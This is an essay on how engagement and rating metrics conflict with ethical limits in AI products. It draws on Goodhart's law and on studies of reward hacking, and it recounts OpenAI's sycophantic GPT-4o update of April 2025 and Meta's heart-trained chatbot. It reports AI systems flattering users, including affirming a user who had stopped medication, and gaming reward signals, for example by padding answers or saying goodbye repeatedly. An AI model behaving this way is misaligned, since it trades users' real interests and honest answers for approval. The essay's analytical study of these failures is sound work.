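# When commercial goals conflict with ethical limits in AI products

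## Whose goals an AI product serves

A company that runs an AI product, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a companion app, must repeatedly decide how the product behaves, including how long its answers are, how readily it agrees with people and which requests it turns down. The company can see whether users came back the next day and kept paying, but it can rarely see whether such a decision left them better off. Figures like these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal that is hard to measure, and the proxies that predict revenue are the company's commercial measures. An ethical constraint is a limit on what the product may do, or on what customers may use it for, that the company keeps even when crossing it would be profitable. A commercial measure and an ethical constraint conflict when relaxing the constraint would raise the measure.

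### Measures that turn into targets

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A treasury might notice that the amount of money in circulation moves with inflation, and start targeting it to control inflation. Banks and borrowers then adapt, and the old relation stops holding. The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is too strong. A shop that aims at higher sales usually does serve more customers for a while, but the link between the number and the goal weakens as people push harder on the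 number.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics, known as Campbell's law. He added that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more it also distorts the activity it monitors. His example was school tests, which are a fair guide to achievement under ordinary teaching but a poor one once teachers teach to the test, which also makes the teaching worse.

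Managers can also start treating a proxy as the goal itself. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this surrogation, and found that it persists even when nobody's pay depends on the measure. The US bank Wells Fargo reduced its strategy of building long relationships with customers to a target for selling each customer more products, which ended in a scandal over fraudulent accounts.

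### Four parties with a stake

A measure can only go wrong relative to somebody's goal, and an AI product affects the goals of four parties. The owner is the company that controls the product, and the people who control that company. It shapes the product by training the model and writing the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before the user's messages. Often one company trains the model and another builds a product on it, so they share control. The user is whoever uses the product. Society is everyone else the product affects, including people who have never used it. The AI system is the fourth party, because training can give it objectives that none of the others chose.

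The philosophers Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, built an account of alignment on these four; their word for the owner is "developer". An assistant is misaligned, on their account, when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and they list six ways for that to happen:

- the system's own objectives win out over the user;
- the system's own objectives win out over society, for instance through misinformation;
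- the user gains at society's expense, say by using the assistant to dominate other people;
- the developer gains at the user's expense;
- the developer gains at society's expense;
- society gains at the user's expense, as when a government restricts the technology too far in the name of national security.

An AI product can also harm users or society without benefiting anyone, as when it causes an accident or when users slowly lose a skill they no longer practise.

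The fourth item matters most for a commercial product. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, calls it "Type 4 misalignment", a label from later work by Gabriel and Keeling, and repeats their observation that it has tended to fall outside the standard framings of the alignment problem. This is because the usual test is whether a system does what the people in charge of it want, and a product that exploits its users on its owner's behalf passes that test.

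The word "disproportionately" matters because every seller takes something from every buyer, if only the price. Gabriel and Keeling give no formula for how much is too much. They turn instead to principles and the question of who should set them, for which they draw a parallel with democratic procedure. They also treat one imbalance as morally harmless, where strong privacy protection may please users but deprive the developer of valuable data. Such a product is aligned in their terms, but it is unlikely to stay on sale if it cannot pay for itself.

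### Where the money comes from

AI companies earn money in four main ways, and each makes a different number worth watching.

A company that sells subscriptions tracks how many people sign up and renew. Each extra message uses computing power that the company must pay for and brings in no revenue directly. But regular use predicts renewal, so the company still cares about engagement, meaning how often, how long and how regularly people use the product.

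Businesses mostly pay for AI models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, so revenue rises with use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that the bill climbs quickly if customers do not manage it, and that some organisations have already cut back. Sellers like to show investors their net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the figure for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

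Advertising revenue depends on how many ads people see and how often they act on them, and both grow with time spent in the product. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August put the ad business on course for $1 billion a year.

Companies that sell to governments measure success by the value of the contracts they win and renew. A single government customer can offer a large sum along with its own terms of use. A company that refuses a use the government insists on may lose the whole contract in a day, while one that flatters its users a little less may lose only a little engagement.

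Only part of the AI industry's business currently depends on engagement the way social media does, though critics often describe the industry in those terms. In August, OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about 2% of the roughly $50 billion in total annualised revenue it reported for the end of September, and its president says most of its revenue now comes from businesses. At Anthropic, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest, according to Sacra, an investor-research site that restates the company's stock-market filing.

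Both companies are under heavy financial pressure. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) takes these figures from the company's amended filing of 2 November, and the quarterly numbers in Rijo add up to the same totals. Anthropic earned $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on computing power at short notice and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a positive margin of 15% excluding the donation charge and stock-based pay.

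OpenAI is in a weaker financial position than Anthropic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The two companies' revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

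A company that is losing money can still turn business away if investors have given it enough to live on, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But investors who fund losses expect growth, and Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, which is about 27 times its revenue for the nine months to the end of September. It has had public shareholders since 19 November, when its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

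All the leading companies profess a wider purpose than profit. Anthropic warns buyers of its shares in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public benefit. Lévesque, a law professor who compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, concludes that all three favour money over mission whenever the two are in tension. The companies' accounts show a strong motive for doing so, but finding out whether they always act on it requires examining their decisions.

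### Measurement failure, conflict of interest, externality

When a commercial measure goes up and somebody is worse off, the right remedy depends on who is worse off. The car trade offers an everyday example for each kind of person affected.

Suppose a car dealer pays its sales staff by the number of cars they sell, and they start selling cars at a loss. This is a measurement failure, because the number of cars sold is a poor measure of the dealer's own goal, profit. The dealer will want to fix this as soon as it notices, and a better measure, such as profit per sale, would solve most of the problem.

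A garage tells a customer that the brakes need replacing when they would last for years. The garage's figures are accurate, and its owner is content with them. This is a conflict of interest, in which the owner gains at the user's expense, and better measurement alone does not help. A garage that knew exactly which customers never ask for a second opinion could cheat more efficiently. A remedy has to change what the owner gains or what it is free to do, for example through an independent inspection or a legal duty of loyalty to the customer.

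A workshop fits a very loud exhaust for a driver who loves it, and the noise keeps the driver's whole street awake. This harm is an externality because it falls on people outside the sale. The workshop and the driver are both pleased, so neither has much reason to stop. The neighbors need somebody to act for them, usually a public authority that can set a noise limit or impose fines.

The same behaviour in an AI product can be a measurement failure, a conflict of interest or an externality, depending on its effects. Suppose a company tunes a chatbot to flatter users because flattered users give higher ratings. If users tire of the flattery and leave within a year, the company has a measurement failure, because the ratings were a poor guide to its own interests. If they stay, keep paying and make worse decisions, it has a conflict of interest. If a user made overconfident by the flattery talks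 a relative out of seeing a doctor, the harm to the relative is an externality. A rough test is whether the owner would change the product out of self-interest if it knew all of the product's effects. If it would, the problem is a measurement failure. If it would not, the problem is a conflict of interest when users are harmed and an externality when other people are.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers its effects on wider groups. Direct alignment mainly requires better engineering, while social alignment requires governance because engineers cannot remove the conflict between individual and collective goals. This distinction works well for the dealer and exhaust cases. The garage case is harder to classify because the company and the user both operate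 a chatbot in some sense, and a two-way split can hide the conflict between them.

Only measurement failure is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, in which a measure stops tracking what the people who rely on it chose it to track. The garage's revenue still tracks exactly what the garage wants. Conflicts of interest and externalities resemble Goodhart's law from society's point of view. Societies let companies pursue profit largely because profit is a decent proxy for meeting people's needs, but profit from needless brake jobs or from keeping residents awake doesn't reflect needs being met. All three problems are alike enough that similar formal models can describe them. In practice they differ greatly, because the dealer can replace the measure that harms the business, while the garage's customer and the street's residents are harmed and have no such power.

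The same case can be both a conflict of interest and a measurement failure. People within a company have different time horizons, so a product team may hit this quarter's target by exploiting users in a way that later costs shareholders heavily in lawsuits. That is a conflict of interest with the users and a measurement failure for the shareholders. Companies also have a motive to present every conflict of interest as a measurement failure, because choosing the wrong metric is more forgivable than profiting at users' expense, and outsiders seldom have the internal data to tell which happened. Lange offers a way around this problem. He argues that when engagement, retention or satisfaction scores shape how a company tunes an assistant, the company's loyalty to users can be in conflict whether or not anyone has been harmed, and that the company should eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or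 stop the activity.

### The case for expecting interests to coincide

Most of the time, companies make money by giving people something they want. A coding assistant that writes broken code loses customers. Gabriel and Keeling grant that it will often be in developers' interests to meet users' short-term needs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a study of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, argues that many of the practices that protect developers also fulfil their duties to users and society. Publishing an agent's track record builds trust, guards the developer against charges of negligence and lets users judge the risk for themselves. Limits on reckless use protect third parties as well as the developer's reputation and legal position.

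Competition also benefits customers. According to Nolan, price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and that money stayed with customers. Companies can compete on trust as well. When OpenAI put ads into ChatGPT, many users were furious, and Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the decision, according to Landymore. Anthropic evidently expects its restraint to be profitable.

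The argument is strongest where buyers can judge what they get and can leave. A business that spends millions on tokens can run its own tests and switch suppliers. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a marriage or a pension is in a weaker position because, as Lange points out, users cannot see the training data, evaluations or monitoring, and have no independent way to check that the system works in their interest. People who aren't customers have no business to take elsewhere. Even paying users base their trust on what they can notice. ChatGPT's users could see the ads and object to them, but would have found it much harder to spot a change in training that made its answers slightly more agreeable.

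## Why pushing a measure harder can reverse its effect

A slightly more agreeable chatbot is often a better one. People learn more from an encouraging tutor, so at first their ratings rise for good reason. If the company keeps training for higher ratings, the advice can eventually get worse even as the ratings rise. Goodhart's law predicts that optimizing for a measure will make it track the goal less closely. It does not explain when further optimization merely stops helping and when it does harm, which depends on why the measure tracked the goal in the first place.

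### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often operate together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scorer picks partly for quality and partly for luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by submitting two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. No choice of measure avoids this problem entirely, but it is the mildest of the four because a higher score usually still predicts a better model. If quality and noise follow bell curves of the same width, models that score ten points above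 the mean are on average five points above it in quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs because a measure that works in ordinary conditions may fail in extreme ones, and optimisation moves towards the extremes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot with three answers to a question. It gives a good answer (acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) another 49%, and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The reward signal, a score used in training to make some responses more likely than others, is correctly higher for the good answer (0.62) than for the mediocre one (0.48), but it is highest for the bad answer (0.64). Anyone who checked the score on only the two common answers would think it reliable, yet a system that maximises it will always give the bad answer.

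Moderate pressure helps even here. If the company generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84. If it generates a hundred, the average falls to 0.47, because the bad answer turns up at least once 87% of the time and gets the highest score whenever it does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in training, where high scores go with real quality early on but no longer do once training reaches unfamiliar kinds of output.

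Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure without changing what connected it to the goal. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a score may favour length, but padding an answer does not make it thorough. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on surface features of its answers lengthened them to around the length limit. Its score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed near zero.

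Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In a traditional story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Each extra version is another chance of a lucky score, so the companies were exploiting the noise as well as looking for a better model. When the researchers entered two different versions of one model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. More votes would reduce the noise, but only a rule against withdrawing scores, which the researchers recommend, would stop companies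 from hiding the unlucky ones.

### What the score leaves out

Even a score without noise does damage if it omits something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several things and a system whose objective lists only some of them. All of these things draw on a limited resource, such as users' attention. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every unlisted thing ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resource on a listed thing and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

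Their example is a content feed with four sources of value: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of those amounts can add up to at most 100. A balanced feed has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, the feed ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total value of about 14.1.

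That is a loss but hardly a disaster. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the result becomes arbitrarily bad, whichever items are on the list. The first is that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, as when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less and less relative to what must be given up for it. The second is that at least one omitted thing can fall very low. AI products differ on this second condition. A coding assistant whose makers ignore its tone can become curt but little worse, whereas if the makers of a companion app ignore its users' mental health, that can decline much further.

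Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to keep everything the objective leaves out at its present level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has a full list of what to protect. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always covers what people currently care about most. This works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

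Both remedies also assume that whoever sets the objective wants it to include what it omitted. An owner whose revenue rises as users' well-being falls has little reason to revise the objective, so the remedies suit measurement failures better than conflicts of interest.

Even a complete list of what matters is not enough if the weights are slightly off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long wait before the next one. If the designers give even a small reward for being at the intermediate stage, the system earns the most on average by staying there permanently. A company risks the same mistake if it treats return visits as valuable in themselves, when they matter only as a sign that the product helped.

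### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

Economists had studied this problem in wage design. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who divide their attention between several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. It opens with a case like Campbell's, the dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect unmeasured work such as encouraging curiosity.

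Their first result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and the job is worthless without some care. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on care earns the builder less than an hour spent on speed, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

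This stark result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. More generally, the best bonus for measured work rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task adds to the burden of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes burdensome by itself. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for the measured task should shrink, possibly to zero. When doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus promotes the unmeasured task too. For example, rewarding a coding assistant for code that passes tests probably also encourages code that works for customers. But for a chatbot that gives personal advice, pleasing people often conflicts with correcting them.

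The model fits some evidence from business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on how electronics firms chose between employing their own sales staff and using independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was that managers found individual sales hard to measure.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They assume that a trained system gives weight λ to its score and 1 − λ to its designer's real aims. An unscored quality then gets only 1 − λ times the weight it deserves, which is proportionally less than any scored quality gets. Developers have an advantage over employers because they can often calculate in advance which qualities a reward model overweights. Wang and Huang suggest using these calculations to predict faults such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at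 the expense of truth or the users' interests.

They conclude that such distortion is inevitable under any finite evaluation. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a small λ means a small loss and the proof sets no minimum. Their argument about AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, is more troubling. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and twenty tools in 190, so if the testing budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, testers will check a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

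Besides weakening bonuses, employers can forbid the activity that competes with the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such constraints as a substitute for incentives and expect employers to use them where performance is hard to assess. An ethical constraint on an AI product can serve the same purpose.

### A worked example with flattery

Suppose a company has E units of effort to spend on improving a chatbot, counting training, tuning and product experiments together. It spends u on making the chatbot more useful and f on making it more flattering. Users' ratings give the measured score, M, and their true benefit is V:

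M = 4√u + 3√f

V = 4√u − f

The square roots mean that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Usefulness counts equally in both formulas, while flattery raises the score and does steady harm. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was too flattering.

To get the highest score, the company divides its effort between usefulness and flattery so that the last unit of each adds the same amount to the score, which happens when 2/√u = 1.5/√f. The solution is u = 0.64E and f = 0.36E. The score, M = 5√E, always rises with effort. The users' benefit, V = 3.2√E − 0.36E, peaks at about 7.1 near E = 20 and reaches zero near E = 79. Beyond that point, users would be better off if the company had never worked on the chatbot. The company's motives and its division of effort stay the same throughout, but the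 gains from usefulness taper off while the harm from flattery keeps growing in proportion to E.

Now suppose the company adopts an ethical constraint that f may not exceed 1. At E = 25, the score drops from 25 to 22.6, and users' benefit rises from 7 to 18.6.

| Effort E | Score M, no cap | Benefit V, no cap | Score M, capped | Benefit V, capped | Shadow price of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
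| 10 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 7.0 | 22.6 | 18.6 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 50.0 | −4.0 | 42.8 | 38.8 | 1.30 |

The shadow price in the last column is the rate at which the score would rise if the company loosened the cap. It equals what extra flattery would add to the score minus what the same effort adds when it goes into usefulness. With the cap at 1, the shadow price is 1.5 − 2/√(E − 1).

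The shadow price measures the commercial pressure on a constraint. A company can estimate it without calculus by running an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The company loosens the limit slightly for one group and measures how much the ratings rise. A product manager who wants to remove the limit can then cite that figure.

The pressure grows with effort because usefulness has diminishing returns. With the cap in place, more effort on usefulness raises the score at a rate of 0.67 per unit at E = 10, but only 0.20 at E = 100. Flattery just beyond the cap would raise it at a rate of 1.5 per unit in either case. Below about E = 2.8, the shadow price is zero because the company would not choose more than one unit of flattery anyway. A young company can therefore promise such a limit without lowering its score, and later find that the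 limit lowers its score substantially, even if its values have not changed.

Rivals can also add to the pressure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats competition between organisations as equivalent to optimisation pressure on an AI system, and competing firms have good reason to raise E.

The shadow price would stay constant if the returns to usefulness were constant, so its growth here is not a general law. Even in this example, the shadow price never reaches 1.5, and the cap never lowers the company's score by more than a fifth.

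### When a measure stays safe

The reversal in the example follows from the assumption that flattery does steady harm. Many measures are merely inaccurate, and the effect of pushing them depends on how large their worst errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) first considers errors unrelated to the goal. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that the link between measure and goal weakens extremely slowly. If huge errors are fairly common, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and pushing the measure further can harm the goal.

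For errors of the second kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few commercial measures come close to that. They also simulated a recommender system whose suggestions change what its user likes, and found that optimisation can become harmful even in this simple setting. Tests on fixed past data would miss the problem, because the user's tastes in that data don't respond to new suggestions.

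A measure's errors often depend on the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow for this and find a benign case, in which the measure becomes less informative about the best options while the goal keeps improving. This happens when both the goal and the errors follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the errors. But when huge errors are common and tend to occur where the goal is poorly served, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

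In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied systems that generate several answers and use a score to choose among them. They proved that, for a broad class of these methods, true quality changes direction at most once as the system favors high-scoring answers more strongly. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This makes it practical to search for the best place to stop, and their method for doing so beat ordinary selection in experiments. However, the method needs some trustworthy measurements of true quality, which a company that relies on ratings may not have.

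### More measures, penalties and caps

An obvious defence is to combine several measures, as Manheim (2023) recommends in *Building less-flawed metrics*. He also suggests making the measures harder to game, for example by keeping them secret, choosing among them at random or settling on them only after the work is done. He concedes that secrecy raises concerns about fairness and transparency.

Averaging measures works well when their errors differ, but much less well when they share an error, and ratings and return visits may both reward flattery. Suppose the company in the worked example averages its score with a second one that gives flattery a weight of 2 instead of 3. The users' benefit then peaks near E = 36 instead of E = 20, but it still falls after that. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of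 their errors without eliminating it.

A company can also subtract points from the score for behaviour it dislikes, but some of these penalties have done little in tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained systems on imperfect copies of it. Some systems were penalised for drifting away from the original system, but at the same amount of drift, their true scores were not measurably better than those of systems trained without the penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a correction for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

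Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a non-negotiable requirement should be a hard limit instead of a penalty with a fixed weight. In well-behaved problems the right weight is the shadow price, which developers rarely know beforehand. In one case they describe, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. In less well-behaved problems no weight works. In one of their examples, any weight below 1 makes the system ignore the limit, and any above 1 makes it follow the limit far more strictly than necessary, which reduces performance.

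Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that it can allow more flattery as the company's effort grows. In the worked example, a penalty of 1.09 per unit of flattery has the same effect as the cap of 1 when effort (E) is 25. If the company keeps that penalty while effort grows to 100, flattery rises to about 1.35, although nobody has decided to allow more. People can also relax a penalty without admitting it, because lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a cap from 1 to 1.35 is a visible decision that somebody has to defend.

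Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties remain sensible for mere preferences, and they warn that a system may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data. A cap on flattery is also difficult because no company can measure flattery directly. The company would have to cap an automatic detector's estimate, and training against that detector will tend to favour flattery it misses. Manheim's methods against gaming apply to the cap too. For example, people who tune a chatbot cannot tune it to pass specific flattery tests if they do not know which ones the company will use.

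## Training and releasing models on what users like

A company can limit flattery only if it can detect it. In April 2025, OpenAI had several ways to find out whether users liked a new version of ChatGPT, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released an update that users had preferred in trials, then withdrew it within days because the flattery had become absurd.

### How a thumbs-up reaches the model

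OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers to prompts. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, is safe, or follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Others reflect whether users like the answer. The outcome depends on the signals' relative weights, so adding a new signal can unintentionally weaken an old one.

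AI companies learn what users like partly from one-click ratings. Training on such signals significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT also showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and recorded which one they preferred. Schechner and colleagues report that staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

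After engineers combine their changes into a candidate model, OpenAI checks it in four ways. Offline tests run it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff talk to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations test for dangerous behaviour. A small A/B test compares thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among real users. People then decide whether to launch the model. In April 2025 the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and did not cover flattery of well-meaning ones.

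This process uses user approval twice, as a reward in training and as evidence for release. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training will produce more of it, and the more flattering model will then look better in the A/B test.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes they together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a test of each change's contribution.

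Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of ChatGPT and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that, in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often users returned mattered a great deal to the company. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that some colleagues had asked why it would matter.

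Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, the company overrode it because of the figures from users.

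OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious cases. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking the truth. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

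The A/B test missed a problem that the public noticed in two days. It measured whether people liked the answers they received, which they did, but not what they would think on seeing the same praise given to a stranger's bad idea. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is probably only part of the answer, because HH had also done better on daily returns, a longer-term measure than clicks.

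OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback ended the widely publicized failure after four or five days but left a milder form of the same fault as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

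Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some had talked to it for weeks or months, so HH can explain little of what happened to them. Case reports also cannot show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and among 800 million weekly users, some crises would coincide with heavy use by chance. Even so, in several of the conversations ChatGPT gave answers that no careful adviser would give, whatever the user's state beforehand.

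After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about personality, deception or reliability block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. Its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

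### Training a chatbot to win hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much effect the thumbs-up signal had. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment that Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran on its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can attach a heart to an answer they love, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but chose hearts partly because they correlated most strongly with user retention. New users whose share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

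The researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, on a million examples of answers with and without hearts. Its predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

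| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain in hearts is small in absolute terms, from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and safety scores fell.

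The farewells are a clear example of causal Goodhart. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to say goodbye over and over, sometimes in reply to gibberish, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. HH instead tried to prolong conversations. Two similar signals produced opposite habits, which suggests that a company cannot easily predict how a given kind of feedback will distort its chatbot's behavior.

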